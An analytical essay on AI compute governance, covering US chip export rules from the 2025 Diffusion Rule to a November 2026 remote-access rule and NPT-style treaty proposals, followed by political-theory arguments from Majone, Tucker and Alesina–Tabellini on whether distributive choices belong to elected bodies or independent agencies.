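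Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, list this kind of withdrawal as a possible result of a strict rule, and note that large countries are especially able to apply their laws to conduct abroad. They doubt that the United States or the EU will impose its AI rules on everyone, because other countries have too much at stake. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. Small countries would then avoid having a single foreign rulebook imposed on them, but their developers might have to follow several.

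Conditions on market access can also keep foreign suppliers out. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. If a country with no cloud companies of its own copied this law, it might have nobody to host its most sensitive systems.

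International limits on training would affect what a country's developers can build. No such limits exist yet, but the United States has rewritten its chip export rules several times.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, but could also improve healthcare and education in the right hands. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the rule's designers wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and a few allied countries while letting most ordinary trade continue.

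The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, then made exceptions by country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certified how they would use the chips |
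| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Israel and Poland | Licences likely up to a national cap, then refused |
| Embargoed | Macau and 22 countries, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

The embargoed group consisted of countries under American arms embargoes, so it included Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, which are not serious rivals in AI.

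BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Each middle country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government that gave the United States certain assurances could double its cap. A company outside the embargoed countries could also import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

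If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a company with 1,700 of them would need nearly five years to train a model with 10^26 operations, but less than a year to train one with 2 × 10^25, roughly the size of GPT-4. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one training run could reach 10^26 operations in about two months, which was about double what the most advanced models had used at the time. So the cap did not rule out a frontier model of early 2025, although a run of 10^28 operations would have taken almost 16 years.

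The limits were much looser for chips that American companies owned. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a special status that let it install chips across the middle group if it met strict security standards. It could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle country and 25 percent in the whole group, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 in Brazil, more than Brazil's entire national cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that those chips would not have counted towards the cap. A Brazilian company could apply for a similar status, but only for one country at a time and with a fixed limit, so Brazil could host a great deal of computing only if foreigners owned most of it.

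The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some that foreigners had trained abroad on controlled chips. A Brazilian developer that had trained such a model in São Paulo would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in Chile, and BIS would normally have refused it.

### Who objected, and who had reason to

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed that every country in the middle group had the same starting cap, whatever its size. That allowed Iceland about one H100 for every eight people and India one for every 29,000. India and Israel complained about being in the middle group. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that the rule divided the EU's internal market, since Poland and Portugal were in the middle group while Germany and Spain counted as close allies. Rhodium also warned that fixed caps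 might become obsolete.

Some American critics, including Brookings in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, thought the rule would harm the United States. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned that it might backfire if countries that could not rely on American chips helped China build an alternative. The Carnegie Endowment took that danger seriously but thought it would be greatest under a stricter policy that also cut off allies. It considered the rule's basic structure reasonable and suggested a larger group of favoured countries, a higher cap for India and a clear path for others to move up. Such a path would also have answered the suspicion that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

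The cap probably did little to restrict the poorest countries. The Carnegie Endowment thought 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial demand in most places, because most data centres contain far fewer. If an H100 costs $30,000, then 50,000 of them cost $1.5 billion, excluding the building and electricity. A government that cannot raise that money loses little from the cap. The cap mattered more to large middle-income countries and rich ones outside the alliance, such as India and the Gulf states, which had the money or the demand to reach it.

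### From withdrawal to the November 2026 rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Officials were told not to enforce it, and a formal notice and a replacement were to follow, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The formal rescission took another eighteen months.

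Middle countries became freer to import chips, but they no longer had a published allowance to plan around. If access depends on separate deals with Washington, a small country may wait a long time. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration took months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and that the State and Commerce departments have few staff for such work.

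China's position changed as well. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, which had lobbied for the change, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If those chips were about as powerful as H100s, the approvals amounted to more than 17 times what the Diffusion Rule had first allowed a friendly country such as India. But none of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

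Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Many of the chips went into data centres that sold computing power to China, and some of the hardware was probably smuggled into China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

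On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule against this. Suppliers of advanced chips for a data centre now need a licence if they know it will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the rule covers a lot of work far below the frontier. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

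The rule applies to chips that foreign companies already own. A Malaysian data centre that starts renting enough of them to a Chinese customer needs permission from Washington. Data centres already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. BIS also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. But it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

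The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Jakarta with these chips without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor has to apply for one and wait. BIS may have good reason to trust the American company more, but the exemption also gives that company an advantage unrelated to how well either data centre is run.

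Congress may go further. By 1 December, lawmakers were circulating chip provisions for the annual defence bill, drawn from the AI OVERWATCH Act and three other bills. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions to the final bill, but Lau and colleagues say the wording is still being revised.

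### How a common limit can freeze the order

An international limit on training might look fairer than a list of favoured countries, because it would be the same for every country. A treaty that capped training runs would let other countries catch up with the leader, just as a common cap for companies would let start-ups catch up with the largest firms.

But countries also need chips to run models. If the leader has 5 million accelerators, the follower has 50,000, and each copy of the permitted model needs eight, the leader can run 625,000 copies and the follower 6,250. The leader can therefore do a hundred times as much work with the same model. The treaty would leave that gap in place unless it also dealt with the supply of chips.

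Security standards can have a similar effect. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes five levels of security defined by the research organisation RAND. It says that in 2024 no company met even the third level, which would probably keep out criminal gangs. If a treaty required the fourth level for any training run above 10^26 operations, a newcomer would have to reach it before training its first large model, while an established developer would already have models to sell. A treaty that let only current frontier countries train above the threshold would be harsher, because other countries could not qualify however much they invested.

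A treaty that limits training compute could fix the current ranking of countries and still leave those without computing power better off than a race would. Belfield describes a possible training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100s and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Almost no country could pay for that. A ceiling would stop the gap between countries with and without computing power from growing, and better algorithms would gradually make the permitted models cheaper to train.

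### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, openly preserved the existing division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their compliance. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on countries that can help them develop it to do so. Every member also agrees to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

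Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that most governments found the bargain worth accepting. But the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country considering a similar treaty for AI would be sensible to ask what happens if the leading countries keep the benefits and postpone what they promised in return.

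*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies, by checking whether each country's laws and regulators meet minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. A country with no frontier developers could be certified, so it would not need computing power to keep its access to trade. It would still need a competent regulator, which would cost more per person in a small country, since 40 specialists cost about as much in a country of 2 million people as in one of 200 million.

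Belfield borrows from the nuclear system more directly. He proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor safeguards and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. He also proposes a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Allies could gain a great deal, but a country outside the project would depend on the members' promise to share.

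| Arrangement | What a country without the technology promises | What it gets | What the leaders promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No nuclear weapons; inspections | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | To negotiate on disarmament |
| Trager's certification | Laws that meet international standards | Trade in goods made with AI; possibly chips | To meet the same standards |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Certified regulation and monitoring | Advanced chips, research and a share of benefits | To accept the same safeguards |

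The AI proposals are fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because they would hold the leading countries to the same standards as everyone else. But meeting a safety standard does not reduce a country's advantage the way disarmament would. The closest equivalent to disarmament would be a limit on the leading countries' total computing power, or a requirement that they hand over some of it.

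The peaceful half of the nuclear bargain is also harder to copy for AI. Most nuclear power stations can run on uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb, but the same chips can serve hospitals and train dangerous models. The leading countries could keep the chips and offer access to finished models, which would be like selling electricity instead of helping to build a power station. That would be safer, but they could cut off access whenever they liked.

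### What countries without chips can bargain with

Several countries that joined the NPT could have built a bomb, so other countries had reason to offer them something in return for restraint. A country with no accelerators cannot credibly threaten to train a frontier model. Belfield notes that each of the nuclear-related goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He regards this as an advantage, because a concentrated industry is easier to monitor. Concentration also lets the few countries with those companies enforce a limit without much consent from the rest.

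Other countries still have some bargaining power. Data centres need land and electricity, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States will struggle to build enough power capacity without allies such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Malaysia can make chip smuggling easier or harder. Poor countries with little spare electricity and few data centres have less to offer.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool enough computing power to make their rules credible and their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible. Ten countries with 5,000 chips each would have 50,000 in total, enough to keep important public services running if a foreign supplier cut them off. They would have to agree on where to put the chips and who could use them first in a crisis, and whichever country hosted them would have power over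 the others.

If bargaining power decides the outcome, benefit sharing will depend largely on leading countries' generosity or their need for cooperation. It could take the form of money, chips or access to models. If frontier developers earned $200 billion a year and paid 1 percent into a fund for the 4 billion people in poorer countries, the fund would receive $2 billion a year, or 50 cents per person. People would hardly notice that amount, but the fund could instead buy about 67,000 H100s a year at $30,000 each, not counting electricity. That is more than the Diffusion Rule's national cap. Access to models would cost developers less, because serving another customer requires no new training run. But people who speak only Hausa or Quechua would benefit little from a model that works badly in their language.

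### What lower risk is worth

Countries without computing power also gain if frontier rules work. A pandemic started with a model's help would spread to them too, and it might do more damage where hospitals are weak. A country benefits from preventing one whether or not it has signed any agreement.

Such a country may still have reason to oppose some rules. Suppose an AI disaster would kill one person in ten everywhere, and a treaty lowers its yearly chance from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In a country of 50 million people, that would prevent an average of 5,000 deaths a year. Suppose the treaty also slows the spread of useful technology and costs this country $100 million a year, or $20,000 for each death prevented. A rich country would consider that a bargain. But if this country could save a life for every $5,000 it spent on mosquito nets, the same $100 million would save 20,000 people.

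These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the risk so precisely, but they show how a government could believe the warnings about AI and still object to its share of the cost. If the leading countries paid the $100 million, this country could have both the treaty and the nets. It is reasonable to ask them to pay, since they own the companies and would also be safer.

### People without a vote

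Indonesians cannot vote out the American officials who decided that Indonesian companies need licences. This is a problem for the argument that elected bodies should make such choices because voters can remove them. Congress answers to American voters, but its chip laws also burden people in other countries.

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl stated the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. American interest rates, for example, affect borrowers in Ghana, and even a decision about whether to hold a vote affects people. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. Because that is impractical, he considered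 alternatives such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or compensating the people they harm.

Under a narrower principle, only those who must obey a law get a say in it. This would exclude many foreigners whom an export ban affects, because refusing to sell someone a chip does not require them to do anything. The November rule, however, requires a Malaysian company to meet conditions before renting out machines it already owns in Malaysia, so the company has a claim to be heard even under this principle.

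Defenders of national legislatures can reply that foreigners are already represented by their own states. Indonesians elect a government that can negotiate with Washington, refuse to sign a treaty or buy from China instead. They can add that no country has a right to American chips, and that Americans would no longer govern themselves if Congress had to give every foreign customer a vote. This reply is good where states actually consent, as they would to a treaty they were free to reject.

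The argument that governments have consented to foreign rules is weaker for export controls, which do not require the buyer's government to agree. American controls also cover certain chips that other countries make with American technology, under a foreign direct product rule, so buying from a factory in Taiwan does not necessarily avoid them. Even where a government does agree, it can accept a bad deal because its hospitals depend on foreign computing. Some governments were never elected, so their consent is weak evidence of what their people want.

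Handing the decision to an independent agency would not give foreigners a vote either, though agencies do sometimes hear from them. A Malaysian company, for example, can send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. By then the rule will have been in force for two months, and BIS does not have to agree with the comments.

The United Nations gives countries without frontier developers a more formal voice. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so these countries have an overwhelming majority. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These could give a small country expert advice it could not afford by itself and a place to object publicly. But governments hold the votes, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one, the same as India. The Assembly's resolutions cannot require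 the United States or any other country to sell chips. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

A national legislature could do some of what Goodin suggested without giving foreigners a vote. It could require officials to assess a chip rule's effects abroad before it takes effect, and set aside money for countries that lose from it. Domestic voters would be paying for foreigners who cannot vote in the country's elections, so the next legislature might well cut the money. Countries that relied on this money would be safer with a treaty, though treaty promises can also go unfulfilled, as the NPT's promise of disarmament has.

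## The argument that distributive choices belong to elected bodies

Long before frontier AI, people argued that voters should be able to remove whoever decides who loses from a rule. The fullest versions of this argument come from disputes about the European Union and central banks, where unelected officials have a great deal of power. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, defended the EU's regulators against the charge that they were undemocratic. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defended independent central banks but thought that many other agencies had more freedom than a democracy should allow. Both favour delegation under the right conditions, so the limits they put on it would be hard to dismiss as hostility to experts.

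### The argument in steps

Neither of them writes the argument as a list, but their texts together give something like this:

1. Some public decisions can make nearly everyone better off, while others mainly move money or advantages from one group to another.
2. Experts can work out how to reach a goal that nearly everyone shares. They have no special knowledge of whose gain should count for more when groups want different things.
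3. A government owes the people who lose from a binding decision a hearing beforehand and a chance to vote against whoever made it.
4. Voters can remove legislators, but they cannot remove the members of an independent agency.
5. Legislators can pay the losers or offer them something in another policy, which an agency with a single task usually cannot do.
6. Therefore, elected bodies should make the big distributive choices, and independent agencies should work within the limits those bodies set.

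Under this argument, a parliament can leave some technical rules to an agency. The agency could decide how high a flood wall must be, but the parliament would have to decide which of two similar villages to leave unprotected when the budget covers only one wall.

### Majone on regulation and redistribution

In *Regulating Europe* (1996), Majone divided public policy into regulation, which aims to increase efficiency in everyone's interest, and redistribution, which helps some people at the expense of others. If a common safety standard for kettles saves every country money, people will mostly care whether it works, and experts can defend it by its results. But experts can't use results to prove to taxpayers in one region that they should pay for pensions in another. Majone thought that redistributive policies need a majority's consent and decision-makers who must answer for them.

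That explains which tasks experts may handle, but not why politicians should hand any over. Expertise is not a sufficient reason, because politicians can hire experts and already write very detailed tax laws. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) gives credibility as the main reason. Suppose a water company is considering spending £1 billion on pipes that it cannot move once they are in the ground. A politician facing an election may be tempted to force water prices below cost. Investors who expect this will not pay for the pipes, and customers will end up with leaks. An independent regulator with no election to win can more believably promise not to force prices below cost, which may benefit both the company and its customers.

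Majone admits that the division is untidy in practice. An environmental measure may destroy jobs, and a merger decision may affect a country's whole industrial policy. When such side effects are large, he writes, they create value conflicts that only policymakers who answer to voters should resolve. So these policymakers sometimes need to overrule even a good regulator, and it is difficult to allow this without making the regulator's independence worthless.

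Majone thought Germany's competition law handled the overruling of regulators by politicians well. If the Federal Cartel Office blocked a merger, the companies could appeal to the Minister of Economics. The minister had to weigh the office's findings against the advantages for the whole economy and obtain an opinion from a separate body, the Monopoly Commission. Because everyone could see when a minister had intervened, ministers rarely overruled the office, although one did so to approve a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB. Majone wanted overruling to be neither too easy nor too difficult, and wanted regulators to give reasons for their decisions so that courts, experts and the public could criticise them.

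This position is milder than it might seem from the numbered argument. An elected politician makes the final decision on serious conflicts, but an agency may decide first, and usually no further decision will be made.

### Tucker's test for independent agencies

In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Tucker (2018) counts an agency as independent only if its policymakers have secure jobs, it controls its own policy instruments, and its budget does not depend on yearly approval. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, qualifies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, does not, because Congress can pressure it through its budget. A department whose head the president can dismiss is even less independent, so Tucker's limits on independent agencies apply to it with less force.

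He would allow delegation to a fully independent agency only if three conditions hold:

- The public broadly agrees on the purpose. Hardly anyone wants more financial crises, whereas people disagree bitterly about environmental policy.
- Politicians would have trouble keeping their promises if they ran the policy themselves.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values. Tucker's examples of policies that fail this condition are tax and social security.

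Like Majone, Tucker does not think expertise justifies delegation. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. His main reason for delegation is also credible commitment, but by itself that reason would justify delegating too much, because nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises. The economist Alan Blinder once suggested giving parts of tax policy to a body like the Federal Reserve. The condition about distribution is meant to keep the argument from extending that far.

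Tucker defends that condition only briefly in The Regulatory Review. He says that citizens instinctively do not want independent agencies to make "big choices on distributional questions or basic values", which will not persuade anyone who doesn't share that instinct. His stronger reason is that elections let people separate their feelings about a government from their feelings about the system. If a minister closes a town's hospital, angry residents can vote for the opposition, but if an official whom nobody can remove closes it, they may decide that voting is pointless.

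Tucker also worries about laws that implicitly delegate distributive choices. One American statute requires the communications regulator to provide a "fair, efficient, and equitable" distribution of radio services. If serving cities is more efficient but serving remote villages is more equitable, the regulator has to choose, because the statute does not rank the two goals. The SEC must protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital, so a new chair can shift the emphasis from investors to companies without a vote in Congress. Tucker wants legislatures to set objectives clear enough for outsiders to monitor. An agency with a clear objective has less room to choose whom to favour, and politicians have less to gain from appointing a sympathetic chair.

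### What losers can get from politicians

An agency can give a hearing to the people a rule harms, and its hearing may be better informed than a legislature's, but those people cannot vote the agency's officials out. They can vote against legislators, though this remedy is limited because voters choose a candidate on many issues at once. If a rule ruins 5,000 people in a country of 50 million, they are unlikely to change an election unless they are concentrated in a few close districts or can win others' sympathy.

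Politicians may do more before an election to help people who lose from a policy than voters do at the election itself. The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini built this into a formal model of who should make policy. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004; working paper dated December 2003) uses a new highway as an illustration. Suppose the road is worth £10 million to commuters but costs nearby homeowners £4 million in noise and lost value. An agency told to maximise the total benefit will build the road, because the country gains £6 million overall. It will not compensate the homeowners, because moving money between the two groups leaves the total unchanged.

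A politician who needs the votes of both groups will compensate the group that loses from the road. In the simplest version of the model, where payments cost nothing to make, the politician makes the two groups' gains equal. The commuters would hand over £7 million, and each group would end up £3 million better off. Real politicians would probably stop well short of equal gains, but they could provide enough compensation to make the road acceptable.

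The legislature can often order the agency to compensate homeowners when it knows in advance who will lose. Alesina and Tabellini assume that it does not know, and that nobody can write an instruction covering every possible loser. They also find a drawback to using a politician, who becomes responsible for two tasks that need different abilities. Because he may lose the election if one task goes badly, he has less reason to work hard on the other.

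The homeowners also get their money only because there are two groups of equal size and the politician needs both to win a majority. The same model makes politicians look much worse when there are three groups, because he can then ignore one and still win.

### How Alesina and Tabellini model the choice

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini ask which tasks a society should give to politicians and which to bureaucrats if it had to decide before anyone knew who would benefit. By "bureaucrat" they mean a senior official, such as the head of a central bank.

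The outcome of a policy, *y*, is the policymaker's ability plus effort:

*y* = *θ* + *a*

The policymaker's ability, *θ*, varies randomly around an average. Effort is unpleasant, and he chooses the amount, *a*, before learning how able he is at the task. Everyone else sees only the outcome, so they can't tell whether a good result came from a talented policymaker who hardly tried or a mediocre one who worked hard.

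The bureaucrat wants a reputation for talent, which may bring him a better job later or just satisfy his pride. Observers guess how much effort he made, subtract it from the outcome and treat the rest as ability. Each extra unit of effort therefore makes him look one unit more talented. He keeps working until the burden of another unit would outweigh the gain in reputation. Observers expect this effort, so they don't overrate him, but if he worked less than they expect, he would look less talented than he is.

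The politician wants to win the next election. Voters compare the outcome with what they would expect from an average replacement and keep him if he does at least as well. He gains nothing more by doing much better than that, so he works only until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra effort.

This is why, in the model, bureaucrats are better suited to tasks where ability varies widely. The outcome of such a task depends mostly on talent, so a little more effort hardly changes a politician's chances of re-election. But observers can learn more about a bureaucrat's talent from the outcome than they could with a simpler task, so he has more reason to make it good. Politicians are better suited to simple tasks, which almost anyone can do.

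For illustration, suppose ability produces £3 million of public benefit on average, with a standard deviation of £1 million, and each policymaker's disutility from effort is half the square of that effort. Re-election is worth 1 to the politician, and each £1 million of perceived ability is worth 1 to the bureaucrat. If everybody benefits equally from the policy, the bureaucrat's effort adds £1 million and the politician's adds £0.4 million. The politician wins re-election half the time.

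### Dividing a cake among three groups

Suppose the policymaker also decides how to divide the benefit among three equal groups of voters. The politician needs the support of only two groups, so he gives each of them half the benefit and the third group nothing.

The two favoured groups expect the incumbent to keep favouring them if he stays in office. They don't know whom a challenger would favour, so each expects, on average, one third of a challenger's cake, or about £1.07 million. Each group's half of the current cake is worth more than that as long as the whole cake is worth at least £2.15 million. The average politician produces £3.22 million, so the incumbent can do considerably worse than average and still win. His chance of re-election rises from 50 to 86 percent, and his effort falls from £0.4 million to about £0.22 million.

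The bureaucrat's reputation depends only on the size of the cake, so he has no reason to court a majority or to disobey an order to divide the cake equally. He still adds £1 million through effort, so the average cake is £4 million and each group gets £1.33 million.

The danger is that nobody gives the bureaucrat such an order, or that he ignores it. Alesina and Tabellini call this kind of bureaucrat "unfair". He divides the cake arbitrarily and might give all of it to one group. The last column of the table compares the three arrangements from the viewpoint of a cautious voter who does not yet know which group he will belong to. To this voter, four times as much money is worth only twice as much.

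| Who divides the cake | Average size | What the groups get | Average value to a cautious voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrat told to divide equally | £4m | £1.33m each | 1.15 |
| Politician | £3.22m | £1.61m, £1.61m and nothing | 0.85 |
| Bureaucrat who gives it all to one group | £4m | £4m, nothing and nothing | 0.67 |

The instructed bureaucrat ranks first, the politician second and the uninstructed bureaucrat last. The politician ranks above the uninstructed bureaucrat because a voter has a two-in-three chance of being in the politician's majority but only a one-in-three chance of being the bureaucrat's favourite. A voter who cared only about the average amount of money would prefer either bureaucrat to the politician.

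The two favoured groups get £1.61 million from the politician instead of £1.33 million from the fair bureaucrat, even though the total to be shared is smaller. Once they know they are in the majority, they will oppose handing the task to the bureaucrat. This is a reason not to treat a majority's support for political control as proof that it is fair to everyone.

The politician's laziness in this example depends on how much he values office. If office were worth seven times as much to him, he would add about £1.1 million through effort, slightly more than the bureaucrat. Alesina and Tabellini's formal proposition is that voters who care only about averages always prefer the fair bureaucrat, but in the discussion before it they make the safer claim that this holds in a wider range of cases than for other tasks. The politician's advantage also shrinks if voters know whom the challenger would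 favour, and in a country with stable parties they may have a fairly good idea.

In practice, majorities usually leave the minority with something, because courts protect some rights and today's majority may expect to lose the next election. These protections are least reliable for a group that is always in the minority. Such a group might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to an unelected official instructed to be fair.

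### What changed between the drafts

Alesina and Tabellini's December 2003 draft offers support for leaving redistribution to elected bodies. They concluded that politicians are better than bureaucrats when a policy has far-reaching redistributive implications, and they thought it risky to remove the welfare state from politics. But even in that draft, the formal result was ambiguous and depended on how easily a society could order the bureaucrat to treat everyone fairly. They preferred politicians because they thought the case of an unfair bureaucrat was more realistic in a complicated world.

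In the 2007 article, Alesina and Tabellini say it is ambiguous whether politicians or bureaucrats should handle redistribution. They still think it may be difficult to give a bureaucrat precise instructions about fairness, but the few bureaucratic bodies in charge of redistribution seem to them to work well. Their evidence comes from India, where an independent Finance Commission shares out revenue among the states by fixed criteria such as poverty, while a Planning Commission made up of politicians did a similar job. The economist Stuti Khemani compared the two and found that the independent commission's transfers matched the stated aims of equity more closely.

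One comparison from one country is limited evidence, and the Indian case contradicts Tucker less than it might seem to, because the commission followed criteria fixed in advance. If elected politicians choose the criteria in public and officials apply them, the officials may have no big distributive choice left to make. The Indian case is stronger evidence against the view that politicians should also decide individual payments.

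Alesina and Tabellini kept the 2003 draft's argument about compensating losers but moved it to a companion paper about policymakers with several tasks. There, politicians are still the better choice if compensation matters. A fair summary of the two papers is that politicians are better at winning losers' consent by compensating them, bureaucrats acting under instructions are better at dividing a fixed sum equally, and it is uncertain who does better when a task involves both.

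In the model, politicians always keep redistributive tasks, because handing out benefits helps them build a majority and win with less effort. Alesina and Tabellini (2005) add in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* that politicians prefer to hand over risky tasks so that somebody else takes the blame. This weakens a common defence of leaving taxes and benefits to legislatures, which is that nearly every country does so. Politicians would keep that control whether or not it was good for voters.

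### The objection that nearly every rule redistributes

Majone's division between regulation and redistribution is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Føllesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why there is a democratic deficit in the EU*, deny that the EU's regulators mostly make everyone better off. Opening a national market to foreign competition may help consumers and exporters but drive firms that sold only at home into bankruptcy. A pollution standard may help people who live near a factory and hurt its owners. In their view, most policies lie between pure efficiency and pure redistribution.

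Calling a rule "efficient" can obscure who loses from it. Suppose a rule gives consumers £100 million and costs small producers £30 million. Economists may call it efficient because the consumers could pay the producers £30 million and still be £70 million ahead. But unless someone makes the consumers pay, the producers are £30 million worse off.

Føllesdal and Hix conclude that distributive policies need democratic contest, in which rival leaders compete for office and argue over policy. This goes further than a right to comment on a draft rule. Voters can discover what they want by hearing alternatives, but an official consulting on his own proposal has little reason to organise good opposition to it.

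If every rule with a loser needed an electoral contest, however, elected bodies could delegate almost nothing. A parliament that sat for 150 days a year and voted on 3,000 technical rules would have to vote on 20 a day, and its members would not read most of them. Their staff, whom voters also cannot remove, would decide instead.

Tucker can accept much of the objection because he reserves only the big choices for elected bodies. He says that no neat line separates politics from administration, and that only politics can settle what counts as political. The legislature must therefore draw the line, which is consistent with the rest of his argument. But legislators sometimes prefer a vague law because it lets someone else take the blame, and in those cases no elected body has drawn the line.

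Føllesdal and Hix show that rules with losers are common, but the existence of losers does not by itself prove that a regulator made a distributive choice. Proving that also requires checking whether another rule would have served the same purpose about as well.

### Central banks as the hard case

The political philosopher Peter Dietsch argues in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2020) that central banks cannot avoid distributive choices. This is awkward for Tucker, because central banks are the agencies whose independence he most wants to preserve.

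Changes in interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently. If a central bank raises its rate by one percentage point and banks pass on the full increase, someone with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays £2,000 more a year, and someone with £200,000 in savings receives £2,000 more. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledged in their 2003 draft that monetary policy affects debtors and creditors, but they considered its distributive effects small compared with those of taxes and spending.

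Tucker could reply that the mortgage payment is a side effect of pursuing a goal that elected politicians set. If the bank must keep inflation at 2 percent and has only one interest rate, it has not chosen to favour savers. This reply worked better before the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to lower long-term borrowing costs. A bank that can reach its inflation target by buying either government bonds or company bonds can choose whether to help large companies borrow cheaply. Small companies that have never issued a bond would benefit much less from purchases of company bonds.

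In his lecture, Tucker proposes rules to limit central banks' distributive choices. A central bank should keep its purchases as small and simple as its goal allows. If it may buy private bonds, it should buy from as many sectors as possible and select the bonds by formula. When an emergency calls for something that neither the public nor legislators had imagined, the bank should consult elected politicians even if the law already permits it to act. He thinks the European Central Bank should have done this.

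Buying bonds by formula still favors some companies over others. If a bank buys bonds in proportion to the amount each sector has issued, the sectors that borrow most will get the most help. Buying equal amounts from each sector would help different companies, so somebody has to choose between the formulas. A legislature could choose in advance, but it would have to understand a good deal about bond markets to choose well.

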